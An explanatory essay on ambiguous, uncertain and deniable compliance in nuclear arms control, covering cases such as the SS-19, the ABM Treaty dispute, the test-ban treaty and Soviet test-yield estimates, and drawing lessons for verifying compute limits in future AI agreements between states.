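# Ambiguous and Deniable Compliance in Arms Control, and What It Means for Verifying AI Agreements

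## What compliance means, and three ways it can be unclear

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they develop, hold or use. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their nuclear forces from 1972, and larger groups of states have banned chemical and biological weapons and restricted nuclear tests. A state complies when it does what an agreement requires. Other parties often cannot tell whether it does. A rule may allow more than one reading, the evidence may be inconclusive, or a state that has broken the rule may have an innocent explanation that nobody can disprove in public.

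Researchers expect these old difficulties to recur in agreements on advanced AI. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) studied the history of nuclear treaties to find out what verifying such an agreement would require. By April 2026, the last nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia had expired with nothing to replace it, as Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues noted in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026).

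### From an obligation to a response

Every agreement sets obligations, which are things a party must do or refrain from doing. Their wording determines which activities are permitted and therefore what the other side should look for. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) traces many of the early US–Soviet compliance concerns to vague or ambiguous treaty language. Some obligations are legally binding, and others are only politically binding. The U.S. State Department's annual report to Congress, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), uses "compliance" and "violation" only for legally binding agreements and "adherence" for political commitments.

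Monitoring is the collection of information about what a party does. At first, states monitored each other from outside their territory, using national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water relied on these means alone. Washington and Moscow had discussed a complete ban but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections, according to Mayhew and colleagues. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the INF Treaty, introduced on-site inspections. Parties can also make themselves easier to watch. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by the United Nations research institute UNIDIR and the London research centre VERTIC, describes one such measure. Under START, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, each side could ask the other to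 open the roofs of its missile silos so that satellites could count the missiles.

Verification is the use of that information to judge whether a party keeps the agreement. Many writers use the word for collecting the information as well, but the narrower sense is useful because different people do the two jobs. Ifft, who worked at the State Department and in the US inspection agency, places verification at the political level in *Witness for the Prosecution* and notes that inspection teams may identify an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". This makes their visits less confrontational and reflects the fact that a judgment may need information from sources the inspectors never see. In Washington, the intelligence agencies supply the factual evidence and the State Department prepares the findings, with the concurrence of the Director of National Intelligence. The work is divided similarly before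 a treaty is in force. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), the State Department writes the verification assessment that accompanies a treaty to the Senate, and the intelligence community produces a separate monitoring assessment.

Verification can produce findings other than a clear yes or no. The U.S. State Department uses the term violation when it has determined that a state acted contrary to its obligations, and "compliance concern" when it has reason to suspect this but "factual or legal uncertainty remains". Its finding on Burma was more cautious. The evidence did not support concluding that Burma had violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2024, but the department remained concerned about Burma's lack of openness about past nuclear work.

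Political leaders then have to decide how much a finding matters, since a missed deadline and a hidden missile force are both breaches. Ifft separates technical or unintentional lapses from militarily significant violations, and puts between them breaches that have little substance but become politically important once legislators or the press take them up. Intent also matters. In the 2005 edition of its annual report, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation and Disarmament Agreements*, the US State Department pointed out that a state may break its nuclear inspection agreement by mistake, whereas an effort to build a bomb is necessarily deliberate. Because no monitoring system catches everything, US and Soviet negotiators from the 1970s on aimed for a more modest standard, which Podvig and Woolf describe as detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond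 to them. Governments sometimes accept less. The US Senate approved the Biological Weapons Convention even though officials had judged throughout the negotiations that it would be hard to verify, according to The Foreign Service Journal.

A party can respond by quietly asking for an explanation, protesting publicly, imposing sanctions, or withdrawing from the agreement. It can also stop meeting some of its own obligations. In 2023 the United States responded to what it called Russian violations of New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear forces, by withholding data and notifications and no longer facilitating Russian inspections. It kept to the treaty's central limits on weapons.

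A court does not normally decide any of these steps. The US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties created no independent organisation to collect data, adjudicate disputes or enforce the rules. They set up a consultative commission, a standing body in which the parties discuss disputed wording and suspicious activity, and each government drew its own conclusions. UNIDIR and VERTIC observe that if the two parties cannot agree there, the complaining party can only take unilateral measures. Treaties with many members usually have an executive council or conference that can vote on a case, and some allow a referral to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member may veto any action. The International Court of Justice can hear some disputes, but usually only if both parties consent. A government's finding that another has cheated is therefore only that government's opinion, and an unclear case can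 stay unclear for as long as the agreement lasts.

### Training runs, chips and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models using software that repeatedly adjusts an enormous number of numerical settings until the model performs well on text, code or other tasks. A single training run at the frontier can occupy many thousands of AI chips, which are processors designed to perform vast numbers of simple calculations at once, for weeks or months. Data centres power and cool the chips and connect them closely enough to work on a single model. They also run finished models for customers, which is called inference. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. It is an imperfect proxy for danger, but it is a common candidate for a limit because more compute has generally meant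 a more capable model, developers can estimate the figure before they start, and a large amount of it takes hardware that others can look for. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, include restrictions on computing hardware among the ways states might make limits on military AI verifiable, because software is hard to check. Baker imagines a rule under which an independent auditor would have to approve training runs above a high compute threshold in advance. He adds that states should ideally update the threshold, since better algorithms reduce the compute that risky development requires.

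### One invented rule, three disputes

Suppose two states, A and B, agree to allow a training run above 10^26 operations only if the state hosting it declares it and lets the other state monitor it.

A company in State A trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations. Four months later it trains the model further, with another 5 × 10^25. It publishes both figures, and State B accepts them. State A counts two runs, each below the limit, and has declared neither. State B counts one run of 1.2 × 10^26, above the limit, and complains. This is textual ambiguity, meaning that the wording of a rule allows two or more reasonable readings, so parties can agree on the facts and disagree on compliance. Satellites and inspectors can't resolve this dispute, because both sides already agree on the facts. The two governments will have divergent readings, or different views of what their agreement requires, until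 they settle what "training run" means. Real treaties have produced many such disputes, some over a single translated word.

Suppose the two states settle that point and agree to add all stages together. State B's satellites then detect a new data centre in State A that gives off heat at close to full load for three months. An undeclared run well above the limit could look like this from orbit, but so could chips answering customers' questions, which is State A's explanation. State A declines to open the company's records, saying they contain trade secrets. This is evidential ambiguity, because the rule is clear but the available evidence does not show whether State A broke it. State A may well be telling the truth, in which case the heat is a false alarm, a sign of violation that appears even though the party has complied.

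In a variant of this case, State A did host an undeclared run of 3 × 10^26 operations in that building, and its officials give the same account of satisfied customers. State B has learned the truth from an engineer at the company, who would go to prison if State B named them. State A now has deniability, meaning that it has broken a rule but can offer an innocent account that others cannot publicly disprove. A state may deny the act itself, as here, or deny responsibility for it, as when it says that a private firm acted against orders. State B's problem is familiar in arms control. Ifft argues that intelligence services will never share all they have, even with the international bodies that judge compliance, because they want to protect "sources and methods."

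People outside the two governments cannot tell the innocent data centre from the guilty one. A recent dispute over an alleged nuclear test is similar. According to RFE/RL's *New START*, a news report from February 2026, a senior State Department official said that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. He cited a seismic event of magnitude 2.75 and accused China of using techniques that make tests harder to detect. China denied breaking its moratorium on testing. The head of the international test-ban organisation, which has its own network of sensors, said that it had identified no event matching a nuclear test on that date, as reported in Ynet's *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026). The public statements alone are not enough to establish whether China committed a deniable breach of a political commitment or the tremor was a false alarm.

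### Situations that only resemble these

Vagueness is easy to confuse with textual ambiguity. A vague term has one meaning, but it is unclear exactly where the term stops applying. If States A and B had limited "very large" training runs, they might understand the phrase in the same way and still be unable to say how large a run must be to qualify. Setting a number, such as the 10^26 used here, removes the vagueness but doesn't settle which of the two ways of counting runs applies.

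A loophole is conduct that the text clearly allows although it defeats the purpose of the rule. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of poison gas. Before the First World War, states had outlawed it only when projectiles released it, and at the Second Battle of Ypres, Germany released chlorine from canisters. Under the invented rule, a company that stops every run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just short of the limit, is using a loophole. State B may resent this and want a new rule, but the company has not broken the existing one. Negotiators sometimes leave loopholes knowingly. The 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, prohibits nuclear explosions, but its drafters made it explicit that preparing for one would not be a breach.

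A secret violation stops being deniable once others can prove it. If the engineer in the last example escapes abroad with the company's records, and outside experts confirm that they are genuine, State A has still cheated in secret, but it can no longer credibly use its story about customers to deny it. The dispute is then about how State B should respond rather than whether a breach took place.

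A state can also be deliberately vague about its policy when compliance is not at issue. For decades, Israel has neither confirmed nor denied that it has nuclear weapons. It never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its silence leaves other states uncertain about its arsenal but raises no question of whether it is complying with the treaty.

### All three in one case

Finally, suppose the two states never agreed on how to count stages. A company in State A publishes the figure for its first stage, 8 × 10^25 operations. The second stage takes place at a site that State B can watch only by satellite, and State B estimates it at between 5 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26. State A puts it at 6 × 10^25 and says the chips spent the rest of their time serving customers. The true figure, which the company and a few officials know, is 1.1 × 10^26.

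If the two stages count as one training run, as State B reads the rule, State A has broken it even by its own figures, which add up to 1.4 × 10^26. If each stage counts separately, as State A reads it, State B's estimate for the second stage can't prove a breach, because its range includes values above and below the limit. State A has in fact broken the rule on this reading too, and has a cover story ready. Settling the definition in State B's favour would establish the breach without further monitoring, while settling it in State A's favour would leave State B needing the company's records, which State A has every reason to withhold. As long as the wording stays open, officials in State A can answer each question about the second stage by arguing about what a training run is, without ever discussing the figure they are hiding.

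## Treaty wording that allows two readings

States A and B could have avoided much of their dispute by defining "training run" before they signed. Real negotiators often notice a gap like this and sign anyway. Diplomats call it constructive ambiguity when wording is left open on purpose so that parties who disagree on a point can still sign. They usually credit the term to the American diplomat Henry Kissinger, who negotiated the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972. In it, the United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait regarded Taiwan as part of China, but did not say whether it agreed. This allowed Washington and Beijing to improve their relations without settling Taiwan's status.

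### Why negotiators leave wording open

Negotiators sometimes accept an ambiguous clause because the only alternative is no clause at all. In the talks on SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States wanted to stop the Soviet Union from encrypting telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. The Soviet side refused. The two governments agreed to forbid encryption only where it "impedes verification", without agreeing when it did. The Soviet Union then encrypted more of the data from its newest missiles. The clause at least allowed Washington to charge a violation, though Moscow answered that the practice did not impede verification. Graham and Ifft (1991), who both worked on US arms control negotiations, describe the clause in *Legal Aspects of Bilateral Arms Control Treaties* as a calculated risk, and point out that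 having no provision would in effect have made the practice legal.

Governments also have to win support at home, where people may back the same agreement for incompatible reasons. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) sorts these reasons into disarmament, stability (limiting the weapons that most tempt a state to strike first) and advantage over a rival. He argues that successful agreements have served several of these purposes at once. Ambiguous wording makes this easier, because each group can find its own aim in the text. Elections add time pressure. Nixon, for example, wanted an agreement with Moscow in time for the 1972 campaign.

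Vague language can also keep options available. Sidney Graybeal made this case in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He was a former US member of the Standing Consultative Commission, where Washington and Moscow discussed compliance with their 1972 agreements. One of those agreements prohibited testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", roughly as a defence against long-range missiles. Graybeal said that if the negotiators had defined this phrase with numbers, the Soviet Union could have designed its tests around them, whereas general language left the United States freer to challenge anything that looked suspicious. He also thought that a precise rule on telemetry could have endangered intelligence sources, since it would have required a list of the data that American monitors needed.

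In other cases nobody knows enough to write a precise rule. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but even a weapon's designers cannot predict its yield exactly. The two sides therefore agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations. Graham and Ifft dislike such wording in a treaty but report that it never caused a problem in this case. The negotiators who limited missile defences in 1972 had a harder task, because they were writing rules for technologies that did not yet exist.

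### The rules for interpreting treaties

No drafter can exclude every doubt about what a text means, as *Article 31*, a chapter of legal commentary, observes. International law therefore has rules of interpretation, and the main ones are in Articles 31 to 33 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Governments widely accept these rules as customary law, so they matter even for states that never ratified the Convention, such as the United States.

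Under Article 31, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in good faith, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble and annexes, any related agreement all the parties made when concluding the treaty, and any related document that some parties made and the others accepted. The interpreter also considers later agreements about the treaty's meaning, later practice that shows the parties agree on it, and other relevant rules of international law. A term can have a special meaning if the parties intended one.

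Article 32 allows an interpreter to consult the negotiating record and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty. The interpreter can use these materials to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, or to determine the meaning if Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or leads to an absurd or unreasonable result.

Article 33 applies to treaties written in more than one language. Each official version has equal authority unless the parties decide otherwise, and the interpreter presumes that the terms mean the same thing in every version. If the versions differ in a way that Articles 31 and 32 cannot resolve, the interpreter must adopt the meaning that best reconciles them, taking into account the treaty's object and purpose.

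The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, which moved nuclear tests underground, also forbids an explosion that sends "radioactive debris" beyond the testing state's borders. According to Graham and Ifft, the English word "debris" includes radioactive gas, while the Russian word, which has equal status, covers only particles. They blame carelessness for the mismatch, and it led to years of charges and denials. Lawyers applying Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties could still disagree. One could conclude that gas counts because the treaty was meant to stop radioactive contamination, while another could conclude that it doesn't because particles are the only thing both versions clearly cover.

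Rivals have similar trouble with the other rules of interpretation. An appeal to a treaty's purpose settles little if the parties signed for different purposes. Later practice counts when it shows that the parties agree, and in a dispute they do not. If negotiators deliberately left a point open, the record of their talks will show disagreement rather than a shared intention. A court could still impose one reading, but none had jurisdiction over the US–Soviet treaties.

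### The "heavy missile" and the SS-19

SALT I, the first round of US–Soviet talks on long-range nuclear weapons, produced two agreements in May 1972. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) froze the number of fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Article II barred both countries from converting launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones, but the agreement defined neither term.

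The United States wanted this limit because of a very large Soviet missile, the SS-9. It also wanted a definition that would keep the Soviet Union's light missile, the SS-11, from growing into something similar. The Soviet delegation maintained throughout the talks that an agreed definition was not essential.

The two sides did agree on a limit for silo size. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* records Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, bargaining over whether to write "significantly" or "substantially" increased. Kissinger then asked whether Gromyko would accept 10–15 percent, and Gromyko said that in general he would. The final understanding limited any increase to 10–15 percent of the silos' "present dimensions". This still left room for argument about how much larger a silo could become. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so making it 15 percent deeper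 adds 15 percent to its volume, making it 15 percent wider adds about 32 percent (1.15² ≈ 1.32), and doing both adds about 52 percent (1.15³ ≈ 1.52).

For the missile itself, the Americans fell back on a statement of their own, which they had drafted by 23 May, according to a telegram in the State Department's published records. They delivered it on 26 May, the day of signature. In it, the United States said it would treat any ICBM as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in operation. The Soviet delegation made clear that it did not agree. An internal American defence of the deal, also in the State Department's records, nevertheless described the Soviets as "on notice" that a much larger successor to the SS-11 could endanger the agreement.

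The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was considerably larger than the SS-11. It appeared to be a heavy missile by the test in the American statement, but Moscow had not accepted that test and treated it as a light one. The Vienna rules favour the Soviet position, because a statement by one party becomes part of a treaty's context only if the other accepts it. The State Department conceded in a 1979 report, printed with the Senate hearing, that the missile's size did not violate the agreement. Some official explanations had led members of Congress to expect that the unilateral statement would control the problem, and Graybeal recalled a complaint that the SS-19 at least violated the agreement "as presented to Congress". He told the senators that such statements did not bind the Soviets.

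Washington raised the SS-19 in the consultative commission in early 1975, and the two sides soon left the matter to the SALT II negotiators. A November 1975 paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library still lists the definition of a heavy ICBM as unresolved. The United States got its definition after seven years, when SALT II set the boundary by launch-weight and throw-weight, which is roughly the load a missile can carry to its target. The Soviet deployment had determined where the line fell, and the SS-19 became the heaviest missile in the light category. The treaty text, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, also capped growth in silo volume at 32 percent, the figure that follows from a 15 percent increase in diameter alone. The treaty never entered into force, although both sides observed it informally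 until 1986.

### Two readings of the ABM Treaty

The other 1972 agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each side only limited, fixed, land-based defences against long-range missiles. Under Article V, neither party could "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components that were sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based. The negotiators attached Agreed Statement D, which covered future systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers that could replace interceptor missiles. If either side created such systems, specific limits on them would be subject to discussion and agreement.

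The relation between these two provisions became urgent after 1983, when President Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence that included weapons in space. In October 1985 his administration announced a new, broad reading of the treaty, which Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, defended. Article II described an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, so Sofaer argued that Article V applied only to those kinds of equipment. On his reading, Agreed Statement D governed everything else, and it restricted deployment but not development or testing. He asked why the negotiators had needed a separate statement about lasers if Article V already covered them.

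Defenders of the narrow reading answered that "currently" introduced a list of examples from 1972 and did not limit the definition, so Article V banned every space-based or mobile system, whatever its technology. Agreed Statement D still had a purpose on this reading, because the treaty permitted some fixed, land-based defences and the statement prevented either side from deploying new kinds of equipment at those sites without further agreement. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, defended this position in speeches in March 1987, after studying the Senate's 1972 hearings, the two governments' conduct since then and the classified negotiating record. Sofaer had used the same negotiating record to argue that the Soviets never accepted a ban on testing future technologies. Nunn concluded that the record as a whole supported the narrow reading.

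The narrow reading is better supported under the Vienna rules. Both governments had publicly described the treaty that way for years, and Moscow rejected the broad reading when Washington announced it. The treaty's purpose also supports the narrow reading. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, quotes Kissinger telling Congress in 1972 that a limit on defences would prevent a dangerous competition and weaken the incentive to deploy more offensive weapons. A party that could freely test space-based defences would be much closer to restarting that competition.

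Political decisions helped settle the dispute. Secretary of State George Shultz called the broad reading justified but said the programme would stay within the narrow one. Congress used its control over spending to hold the administration to the narrow reading. In 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The treaty's best-known violation, the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, concerned provisions outside this dispute.

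### What counts as a nuclear explosion

Parties to the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would agree not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The text does not define an explosion, which matters because weapons laboratories can run experiments in which nuclear material releases very little energy. In a subcritical experiment, conventional explosives compress the material but no self-sustaining chain reaction starts. In a hydronuclear experiment, a chain reaction starts but releases less energy than the conventional explosives do.

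The United States reads the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as a zero-yield ban, which permits subcritical experiments but prohibits hydronuclear ones, however small. Under a looser reading, a hydronuclear experiment releases too little energy to count as an explosion. Early in the negotiations, several nuclear powers wanted to exempt small tests, but their preferred limits ranged from a few kilograms of TNT equivalent to more than a hundred tonnes. France and the United States gave up the idea of a threshold in August 1995, and the other nuclear powers accepted a ban without one by the following summer. The negotiators still did not write a technical definition of a nuclear explosion. Trying to do so could have reopened the argument over thresholds and required governments to discuss sensitive details of weapon design.

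The Vienna rules on treaty interpretation support reading the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as a zero-yield ban. The treaty prohibits "any" nuclear explosion, which is broad wording, and states abandoned exemptions for small tests during the negotiations. Russia's government also told its parliament in 2000 that hydronuclear tests would contradict the treaty. Critics in Washington reply that public statements are weaker than a definition in the text, and that Russian officials might apply a looser standard in secret. Opponents raised the missing definition, among other objections, before the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

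Because the treaty is not in force, its central ban does not yet bind anyone as treaty law. But Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a state that has signed a treaty to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until the state makes clear that it will not join. Lawyers could disagree about whether one very small test would defeat that object and purpose. The American allegation that China conducted a test in 2020 raises the separate problem of proving what happened.

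### The Leap Day understanding

On 29 February 2012, the United States and North Korea announced the results of their talks in separate statements. North Korea would suspend nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and uranium enrichment at its Yongbyon complex, where international inspectors would return. The United States would provide 240,000 tonnes of food aid. Sixteen days later, North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite to mark the centenary of founder Kim Il Sung's birth.

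The two sides disagreed over whether "long-range missile launches" covered satellite launches, which neither published statement mentioned. The United States held that it did, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit uses much the same technology as a long-range missile. Its negotiators said they had warned the North Koreans during the talks that a satellite launch would end the deal. North Korea maintained that a satellite launcher was not a missile and that it had consistently kept satellites out of the understanding.

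Wording that would have covered the launch already existed. In 2009 the UN Security Council had demanded that North Korea conduct no launch "using ballistic missile technology". That demand still applied, so the launch was unlawful whatever the Leap Day statements meant. North Korea went ahead on 13 April, and the rocket failed soon after lift-off. The United States suspended the food aid, and within days North Korea declared that it was no longer bound by the understanding.

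### Does the argument for open wording hold?

The argument for constructive ambiguity is that an agreement now is better than none, that the unresolved point can wait, and that later practice will narrow it.

SALT I is good evidence that an imperfect agreement can be worth having. Its defenders inside the US government argued that it had stopped further SS-9 deployments, which could otherwise have continued indefinitely, and that the United States did not have to give up anything it had planned. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences for three decades despite the quarrel over its meaning. The test-ban treaty is a harder case, because the open wording that helped negotiators finish the text also gave its opponents in the Senate an argument against it. Even so, from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea announced any nuclear test explosions. The Leap Day understanding achieved almost nothing, and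 its collapse made further talks harder to defend in Washington.

Precise wording also takes longer to negotiate, which strengthens the case for signing early. Graham and Ifft contrast the 1972 agreements, which were four pages each and took about two and a half years to negotiate, with START, which ran to more than 800 pages and took nine years. They warn that military technology can outpace negotiations that long.

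Unresolved wording caused no trouble only while neither side was ready to act on it. Nobody could build a space-based laser defence in 1972, so the question of how Article V applied to one caused no dispute for more than a decade. The SS-19 was much closer to deployment, and the missing definition caused trouble within three years. North Korea was ready to launch within weeks of the Leap Day announcements. Laboratories can run hydronuclear experiments at any time, so the open wording of the test-ban treaty was never harmless.

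Later practice is the weakest part of the argument, though it can settle minor points. The ABM Treaty allowed tests of missile-defence equipment only at "current or additionally agreed" ranges, and before signature the Soviets had neither confirmed nor denied an American list of those ranges. In 1975 a new radar appeared on the Kamchatka Peninsula, at a site that was not on the list. The consultative commission eventually clarified which ranges counted and how the parties could add others, but the State Department considered the radar strategically insignificant. With the SS-19, the parties narrowed the meaning of "heavy" in practice by accepting a missile that one side had already built. Years of practice under the ABM Treaty did not stop the Reagan administration from adopting a new reading. Practice also does little to establish a common understanding when other states cannot see it, as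 with low-yield nuclear experiments.

Few people who have worked with these treaties defend open wording without reservations. Graham and Ifft prefer clarity in most cases and would judge the exceptions one by one. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union carried out the INF Treaty successfully for two years while their delegations were still negotiating its detailed inspection procedures. They conclude that goodwill can make up for missing detail, but that detail protects an agreement if goodwill later disappears. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* is more critical of the SALT record and warns that legalistic defences can be self-defeating if a government pays too little attention to the political context of the negotiations. The American statement on heavy missiles fits this criticism because it gave Washington a position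 to cite but did not bind Moscow.

Graybeal told the Senate committee that clear, mutually agreed definitions of what a treaty limits were essential. He favoured general language for duties such as the ban on deliberate concealment, because a precise list would show a cheater what to avoid. By this standard, SALT I should have defined "heavy" and the Leap Day understanding should have defined "missile", since those words determined what each agreement limited. The test-ban treaty fits his distinction less easily. "Explosion" also determines what the treaty limits, but trying to define it might have prevented the negotiators from reaching an agreement.

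## Evidence that does not settle whether a rule was broken

A precise rule is of limited use if the other side cannot measure what it limits. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017). The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1974 and said that they had kept to it from 1976, although it did not enter into force until 1990. They agreed on what the limit meant, but for most of that time American scientists could not place instruments next to a Soviet explosion and had to estimate its size from the tremor it sent through the Earth. They argued among themselves for more than a decade about how to do this, and the answer determined whether the Soviet Union appeared to be cheating.

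### From a tremor to a yield

An underground explosion produces several kinds of seismic wave, including P waves, which are compressional waves that travel through the body of the Earth, and Rayleigh waves, which travel along its surface. To find the P-wave magnitude of an explosion, written mb, seismologists measure the P waves at many distant stations, correct each reading for distance, take logarithms and average the results. A difference of one unit in mb means a tenfold difference in the size of the wave.

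Turning a magnitude into a yield requires a formula fitted to explosions of known yield. The US government had published enough yields from its Nevada tests to produce one. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give this formula for large explosions in Nevada, where Y is the yield in kilotons:

log₁₀ Y = 1.25 mb − 4.95

The largest Soviet tests after 1976 took place at Shagan River, part of the test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. For the south-western part of that area, Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, obtained:

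mb = 4.483 + 0.787 log₁₀ Y

The biggest Soviet tests eventually reached magnitudes of about 6.2. The Nevada formula converts that magnitude to a yield of about 630 kilotons (log₁₀ Y = 2.80), more than four times the limit. The Shagan River formula gives about 152 kilotons (log₁₀ Y = 2.18). The same signal could therefore indicate a large violation or a test almost exactly at the limit.

The difference comes from geology. Nevada is tectonically active, and the hot rock beneath it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The older, more stable ground beneath Semipalatinsk absorbs less, so an explosion of the same size produces a stronger signal at distant stations. Most American tests were also in softer rock, which increased the difference.

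Analysts could still use the Nevada formula if they first subtracted a correction from the Soviet magnitude. Each tenth of a unit they subtracted lowered the estimated yield by a quarter.

| Correction subtracted from magnitude 6.2 | Yield by the Nevada formula |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.20, the US government's figure from 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35, the low end of the seismologists' estimates | 230 kilotons |
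| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's figure for Semipalatinsk | 173 kilotons |

### A "likely violation"

Defense Department studies showed the difference between the sites in the early 1970s, but the government did not accept it until 1977. It then chose a correction of 0.2, although the evidence already supported at least 0.4 for Semipalatinsk. Evernden and Marsh complain that the government never explained this choice. With that correction, the largest Soviet tests appeared to be more than twice the permitted size. In January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that the evidence was ambiguous, but that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty.

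Evernden had done some of the early research on the correction, so he was defending his own work. But some of the evidence against the official figure came from methods that did not depend on the strength of P waves. Regional geology has little effect on the Rayleigh waves that seismologists use for magnitudes, so one formula works for hard rock anywhere. Evernden and Marsh compared the two methods for 33 Soviet explosions and found that the uncorrected Nevada formula gave yields three to four times as large as the Rayleigh waves did. The methods agreed at Semipalatinsk only with a correction of about 0.45. The travel times of P waves, which are closely related to how much energy the rock absorbs, pointed to the same figure.

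Intelligence about Soviet weapons provided another check on the correction. According to press accounts of secret US estimates, several missiles that the Soviet Union deployed between 1973 and 1976 carried warheads of 300 to 600 kilotons. With a correction of 0.2, the estimated yields of five large tests at the Soviet Union's Arctic site were 600 to 800 kilotons, and no known Soviet warhead had a yield in that range. A correction of 0.35 lowered the estimates to 400 to 500 kilotons, within the range of the deployed warheads.

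Even with the seismologists' correction of 0.45, several of the largest Soviet tests since 1978 came out at between 155 and 195 kilotons, above the limit of 150. Evernden and Marsh expected small errors in the formula or differences in the rock to explain the excess, and they argued that the Soviet Union would gain no technical advantage from testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. This is a good reason to doubt that it cheated on purpose, but it does not show that the tests stayed below the limit.

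By 1991 Sykes had reduced the uncertainty by combining P waves with Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust. Of the Shagan River tests between 1976 and mid-1988, only five had average estimates above 150 kilotons, and the highest was 170. He concluded that all the tests were consistent with compliance, but that his method could not reliably detect an excess of 10 percent or less. For example, Soviet scientists later published the yield of a November 1972 test as 165 kilotons, while Sykes's estimate was 154. A test of the same size after 1976 would have exceeded the limit by 10 percent, but a similar estimate would have put it only 4 kilotons over. A larger violation would have been much easier to detect. Sykes estimated the yield of a July 1973 test, which predated the treaty, at 193 kilotons, and he was highly confident that it had exceeded 150.

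### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the two governments let each other measure a nuclear explosion on site. Each set off one test, in Nevada and at Shagan River. They had agreed in advance that each yield would be between 100 and 150 kilotons. One of the techniques, which the Americans called CORRTEX, uses a cable in a hole near the explosive. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed of the wave indicates the yield.

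The governments kept the results secret, but the New York Times reported figures for the Soviet explosion of 14 September. American instruments had measured 115 kilotons and Soviet instruments 122. Sykes and a colleague had already found that these values fitted their formulas for Shagan River. The comparison was valuable because foreign experts had measured no other explosion there on site.

The experiment could not settle the old accusations because it measured a new test, which both sides had planned to keep within the limit, and could not reveal the size of a test from 1979 or 1984. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that CORRTEX, the on-site method, was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Shagan River, so a reading of 115 kilotons was compatible with a yield of about 88 to 150 kilotons. The office judged that seismology was at least as accurate for large explosions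 at this site.

The political effect was probably greater. Michael Krepon recalls in *The return of nuclear testing?* (Arms Control Wonk) that arguments over Soviet cheating had stalled the treaty in the Senate. In 1990 the two governments agreed on a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement of larger tests, and the treaty entered into force that December.

### How much an alarm is worth

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 parties to an agreement are cheating. A monitoring system flags 90 percent of the cheaters, but also 10 percent of the parties that comply. It therefore flags 45 cheaters and 95 compliant parties, so a flagged party has only a 32 percent chance of being a cheater. The system classifies 90 percent of parties correctly, but most of its alarms are false because compliant parties far outnumber cheaters.

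Now suppose a second system with the same error rates checks the 140 suspects, and its errors are independent of the first system's. On average it will flag 40.5 of the 45 cheaters and 9.5 of the 95 innocent parties, for a total of 50. A party that both systems flag therefore has an 81 percent chance of being a cheater (40.5 out of 50).

The second alarm is much weaker evidence if the systems share a source of error. If the second system processes the same data with the same formula, it will repeat every mistake, and the chance of cheating will stay at 32 percent. If it still catches 90 percent of the cheaters but repeats half of the first system's false alarms, two alarms raise the chance of cheating only to 46 percent.

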